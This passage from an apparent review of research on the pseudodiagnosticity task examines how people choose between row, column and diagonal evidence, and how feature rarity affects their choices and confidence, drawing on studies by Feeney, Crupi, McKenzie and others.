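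The case without an anchor is even harder to explain. On the same assumptions, someone who picks two figures has a 68% chance of being right after seeing both for one car, and a 67% chance after seeing a complete row. This small difference fits the results of Tsiourpas and colleagues' inference problems, in which students had no clear preference. But the preference that Anderson and Doherty reported is difficult to explain as good strategy when the difference is so small.

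Crupi and colleagues do not claim that people do these calculations. They allow that most participants may use a simple rule, such as looking for information about whichever hypothesis currently seems more likely. On their assumptions, this rule never gives a worse figure than the alternatives, whatever the prior odds. It is also very close to what Mynatt and colleagues say people do. We therefore cannot tell from the switch from column to row whether people understand the value of evidence or just ask about the car they have in mind.

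### What to assume about an unseen figure

Tweney, Doherty and Kleiter defended the original interpretation in 2010. They used probability intervals, which run from the lowest to the highest probability of H that the known figures allow. They concluded that only the row choice is diagnostic, and that the column and diagonal choices increase uncertainty about H.

An extra figure could increase uncertainty. Suppose we know only that 65% of Xs are economical. The probability of X is then 39% if all Ys are economical and 100% if none are. The row figure, the percentage of Ys that are economical, would replace this range with a single number. A column figure, such as 80% of Xs being reliable, instead adds a second unknown, the percentage of Ys that are reliable. If every Y is both economical and reliable, the probability of X is only 34%, so the range is wider than before.

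This comparison favours the row partly because it lets the reasoner leave out reliability, although the problem states that the car has been reliable. If we include reliability but assume nothing about how common it is in either model, the probability of X could be anything from 0 to 100% even after the row choice.

The main disagreement is over how to represent ignorance. Mynatt and colleagues wrote that there were "no valid grounds" for estimating the hidden figures. From this, Crupi and colleagues infer that every value is equally likely, which gives each figure an average of 50%. An interval analysis leaves out this assumption, so it cannot show that the anchor favours X or that one question will probably be more useful than another.

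The two approaches also suit different goals. A participant who wants to know how strongly fuel economy favours X has good reason to choose the row. In Bond and colleagues' simulation, the row was the choice most likely to give an estimate within 10% of the correct ratio. But the car problem asks which figure would help you decide what car your sister owns, and for that, being right more often matters more than having a narrower range. Crupi and colleagues therefore have the stronger case about the goal. Their assumption that every value is equally likely is more plausible for invented diseases than for cars, because most people have some idea how many cars do more than 25 miles per gallon.

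## Background beliefs about rare and common evidence

People already know something about cars when they are asked about car X and car Y. Feeney and colleagues show how this could matter by giving the sister's car two different features, a radio and a top speed of over 165 miles per hour. Suppose you learn that most Xs have a radio. Under the standard analysis, you should then ask how many Ys have one, but most cars have radios, so you can already guess the answer and will probably learn little. You might do better to ask how many Xs can exceed 165 miles per hour. Few cars can, so if most Xs can, that favours X even without the figure for Y.

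Feeney and colleagues call this kind of evidence implicitly diagnostic because people use general knowledge in place of the missing half of the likelihood ratio. This would make the column choice reasonable when the anchor concerns a common feature, and they expected people to make that choice less often when the feature is rare.

### A version without percentages

In 1997, Feeney and colleagues tested this with yes/no facts instead of percentages. One problem concerned a car with four doors and a radio. Participants learned that model X has a radio, and could ask whether model Y has one (the row), whether X has four doors (the column) or whether Y has four doors (the diagonal).

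As in the earlier birch tree problem, the column question identifies the car whatever the answer, as long as at least one of the two features distinguishes the models. The other two questions identify it only if the answer is no.

The researchers calculated the value of each question by multiplying the probability of each answer by its usefulness. They gave a no the value m and a yes to the column question the value n. If the reasoner is sure that the features distinguish the models, n equals m, and it falls towards zero as this becomes more doubtful. A yes to either of the other questions is worth nothing. In their example, a common first feature has a 90% chance of being present in any model and a rare one has a 30% chance, while the second feature is always common (90%):

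| Question | Common first feature | Rare first feature |
|---|---|---|
| Row | 0.1m | 0.7m |
| Column | 0.1m + 0.9n | 0.1m + 0.9n |
| Diagonal | 0.1m | 0.1m |

The row question is seven times as useful when the feature is rare, because Y probably lacks the feature and an answer of "no" would identify the model. But the row is better than the column only if n is less than two-thirds of m. Someone who is sure that the features distinguish the models should choose the column, no matter how rare the first feature is.

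This analysis is also based on how much certainty a question provides, which can differ from how much it improves the chance of naming the right car. If the models were equally likely at the start, a no to the row question makes X certain and a yes leaves X and Y equally likely. X is at least as likely as Y either way, so the row question can't improve the chance of naming the right car. The column question can, because a no would show that the car is a Y.

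In the experiment, 96 psychology students received four problems, about a car, a house, an engineer and a Spanish holiday villa. The anchor concerned a common feature, such as a garden, for half the students and a rare one, such as a swimming pool, for the other half. In a pretest, other people had estimated that 81% of houses have a garden and 3% have a pool. Two of the "common" features were at only about 50%.

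Students made an average of 2.63 column choices out of four when the feature was common and 1.98 when it was rare, a drop known as the rarity effect. Row choices rose from 1.21 to 1.59, which made up for only part of the drop. Diagonal choices rose from 0.17 to 0.44, although the analysis gives them the same value in both conditions.

Half the students were also given a hint that at least one question would settle the matter whatever the answer. Only the column question can do this, so the hint should have made n equal to m and removed any reason to prefer the row. Yet students who got the hint made on average 3.00 column choices when the feature was common and 1.92 when it was rare, compared with 2.25 and 2.05 among those who didn't. The hint did not reliably change the size of the rarity effect, and there is no sign that it removed the effect. The students' choices moved in the predicted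 direction, but probably not because they reasoned as the analysis describes.

Before choosing, the students rated how useful each question would be. They gave the column an average of 71 out of 100, the row 64 and the diagonal 57, and rarity did not reliably change these ratings. Feeney and colleagues inferred that rarity had influenced the students without their knowing it. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because when two ratings are close, a small change in either can reverse a person's preference.

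### Rule or calculation

Rarity might affect people's choices because they follow a simple rule that rare features are informative, or because they estimate the missing figures and work out which would help most. In 2000, Feeney and colleagues reported two experiments designed to distinguish these possibilities.

The first experiment used percentages again, with the same four topics and 187 students. The anchor was either 10% or 80% and concerned either a rare or a common feature. Feeney and colleagues argued that people who were calculating would consider the feature and the percentage together. If 80% of Xs can exceed 165 miles per hour, the figure for Y is probably very different, so the row will complete a strong likelihood ratio. If only 10% can, the figure for Y is probably similar and the ratio will be close to 1. For a common feature, the 10% anchor should make people choose the row.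 People following a simple rule would instead make fewer column choices for rare features, whatever the percentage.

The column's share of choices was:

| First feature | 10% anchor | 80% anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 42% | 44% |
| Common | 46% | 63% |

Students made an average of 1.70 column choices out of four for rare features and 2.18 for common ones, a reliable difference. The percentage had no reliable effect, alone or in combination with rarity.

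The second experiment changed the context so that the rare feature was no longer unusual. For instance, students learned that both models were sports cars, which makes a top speed of over 165 miles per hour less remarkable. All 104 new participants saw an 80% anchor, and Feeney and colleagues analysed their choices together with those of the students who had seen the same anchor in the first experiment. Students averaged 1.81 column choices for rare features and 2.33 for common ones, and the context did not reliably change this difference.

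They inferred from these results that people have a "hard-wired heuristic" that makes them respond to rare features but largely ignore the percentages and context that determine how informative those features are. They thought the heuristic could still be useful because it lets people draw conclusions from incomplete evidence and sometimes leads them to check the rival hypothesis when they would otherwise keep asking about their favourite.

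The evidence for a fixed rule is weaker than it looks from the averages. The figures from the second experiment include people from the first, so they are not an independent replication. Among the new participants alone, the column's share was 47% for rare features and 54% for common ones, a gap of 7 percentage points, compared with 19 among the earlier students with an 80% anchor. Some people may have taken the context into account. With about 50 students in each group and large differences between individuals, the study would usually fail to detect even a halving of the effect.

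The first experiment is also ambiguous. For common features, the column's share fell from 63% to 46% when the anchor was low, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p < .06). Deliberate calculation would produce this fall, but so would a low anchor shifting attention to Y. The results for rare features are better evidence against calculation, because the anchor made almost no difference to them. The overall rarity effect was only about half a choice in four, so a fixed rule, if there is one, determines few of people's choices.

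Feeney and colleagues' prediction about what participants would do if they calculated has a further problem. In their radio example, people do not need to ask about Ys because they can already guess that most Ys have a radio. This remains true if only 10% of Xs have one. Yet in that case the researchers expected calculating participants to ask about Ys, because the completed likelihood ratio would be far from 1. They had switched from considering how much a person would learn to considering how strong the evidence would be. Someone who reasoned as in the radio example might not produce the predicted pattern, so its absence does not rule out deliberate reasoning.

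Evans, Venn and Feeney (2002) continued the work on this distinction in *Implicit and explicit processes in a hypothesis testing task*. Crupi and colleagues cite the paper's second experiment among attempts to steer people's choices directly toward the row.

### Familiar and arbitrary materials

*Rarity, pseudodiagnosticity and Bayesian reasoning* (Feeney, Evans and Venn, 2008) compared familiar with arbitrary materials and made the idea of a single fixed rule harder to defend. Its three experiments examined which figure people chose and how confident they were after seeing only one figure.

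With familiar materials, people were more likely to choose the row when the anchor concerned a rare feature. A second experiment replicated this, and explicitly telling people how diagnostic the rare evidence was likely to be again made relatively little difference. With arbitrary materials, rarity did not affect which figure people chose, but it did affect their confidence after seeing one figure. Rarity did not affect this confidence when the materials were familiar.

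If people automatically treated rare features as informative, rarity should have affected both measures with both kinds of material. Feeney and colleagues suggested that people must explicitly consider the alternative hypothesis before they choose the row. But thinking about what the evidence might mean for the alternative may also make people less impressed by a single figure. On this account, rarity increases confidence only when people give the alternative little thought.

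The account gives explicit thought a larger role than the 2000 paper did, and it explains how the same people could seem sensible by one measure and careless by another. But it leaves a puzzle about the familiar materials. Suppose you know a house has a swimming pool and that 70% of the houses on street A have one. If only 3% of houses in general have a pool, as people estimated in the 1997 pretest, your best guess for street B is also 3%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 23 to 1 in favour of A. If the feature is a garden, which 81% of houses have, the same 70% slightly favours B. Thinking carefully about street B should therefore make rarity affect your confidence more, not less.

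Alternatively, the choices may have little to do with rarity itself. The rare features in the 1997 and 2000 experiments were a swimming pool, a salary of £60,000, a very fast car and a villa that cost £1,000 a week. All of these suggest wealth, and people may have asked about them because they found them interesting or important. *Relevance-driven information search in "pseudodiagnostic" reasoning* makes this plausible, because changing the relevance of the anchor's feature was enough to change people's choices. This explanation could explain why the percentages and the sports-car context made so little difference, and why the effect on choices disappeared with arbitrary materials, but not why rarity affected confidence with those materials. A better test would use familiar features that are rare but uninteresting.

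### Judging evidence already in view

Better evidence that people respond to rarity itself comes from a different task, in which they judge whether two things are related. McKenzie and Mikkelsen (2007), in *A Bayesian view of covariation assessment*, told 160 students to imagine studying a genotype and a personality trait. The students saw profiles of 50 people, first with only the genotype shown and then with only the trait. In the profiles shown to one group, 10% of the people had the genotype and 10% had the trait. For the other group, both figures were 90%. The students then judged whether a person with both or a person with neither would provide stronger evidence of a relationship.

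If two features are each present in 10% of people and are unrelated, 1% of people will have both and 81% will have neither. If the features have a correlation of 0.5, these figures become 5.5% and 85.5%. Observing someone with both therefore favours this correlation over no relationship by 5.5 to 1, while observing someone with neither favours it by only 1.06 to 1. If each feature is present in 90% of people, the ratios are reversed, and someone with neither provides the stronger evidence.

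Only 16% of the students chose the person with neither the genotype nor the trait when these were rare, but 39% did when they were common. The students had learned how rare the genotype and trait were and used that information, although most still chose the person with both. McKenzie and Mikkelsen suggest that a few minutes of learning could not overcome a lifetime of experience in which the things people have words for are usually absent.

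The effect was stronger with familiar materials. In a second experiment, with 306 students, some looked for a relationship between emotional disturbance and dropping out of high school, both of which they knew were rare. When the records instead stated whether a pupil was emotionally healthy and had graduated, most students chose the informative pupil, the one with "no" for both. Students who judged invented genotypes and personality types usually chose the person with "yes" for both, regardless of how the experimenters had assigned the labels.

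The results show that people can take rarity into account when they interpret evidence. The preference for rare evidence in this task can't come from an attraction to luxury or a habit of always choosing whatever is present, and it is more flexible than the fixed rule that Feeney and colleagues proposed. But the students were shown both observations, so they didn't have to think of asking for a missing figure. Using rarity to decide what evidence to look for is harder than using it to interpret evidence already given.

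McKenzie and Mikkelsen's results fit the 2008 finding that rarity affected confidence with arbitrary materials, but are harder to reconcile with the finding of no such effect with familiar ones. The task format may explain the discrepancy, because their students could compare a rare observation directly with a common one, while someone who rates confidence after seeing a single figure cannot.

### Whether there is a correct choice

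Crupi and colleagues object that researchers cannot say which choice is correct in these tasks once participants can use what they already know. In one of the 2008 problems, a friend has bought a house on either street A or street B, and the house has a swimming pool and a garage. Participants are given the anchor that 70% of the houses on street A have a pool.

The unseen figures are no longer equally likely to take any value. In the condition with common features, participants expected the row figure to average from 49% to 92%, depending on the topic. The features are also related, since a house with a pool is more likely to have a garage. The anchor also provides information about the other figures, because a street with many pools probably has many garages too. To find the best choice, researchers would have to specify all these relationships for each problem, which the published studies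 do not do. Crupi and colleagues conclude that the problems are "daunting for highly sophisticated analysts, let alone for naive reasoners".

This does not undermine the finding that rarity changes people's choices, but it does undermine the claim that it improves them. A simplified calculation even points the other way. Crupi and colleagues suggest that one could represent a mild expectation of rarity with a distribution of possible row figures that averages one third. Suppose that we make only this change to their analysis of the original task, and keep the 70% anchor. The expected gains in the chance of naming the right street are then:

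| Belief about the row figure | Gain from the column | Gain from the row |
|---|---|---|
| Any value equally likely | .074 | .038 |
| Probably low, averaging one third | .038 | .002 |

The row figure is almost useless here because it could change the answer only if more than 70% of the houses on street B had a pool. Yet people choose the row more often in this condition. The calculation is only a rough guide, since it ignores the relationship between pools and garages, but it suggests that the rarity effect does not come from people trying to identify the right street efficiently.

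The effect makes more sense if people want to know how strong their evidence is. If 2% of the houses on street B have a pool, the pool favours street A by 35 to 1, but if 20% do, it favours A by only 3.5 to 1. A similar uncertainty about gardens matters much less, because a garden favours B by 1.1 to 1 if 75% of the houses on street B have one and by 1.4 to 1 if 95% do.
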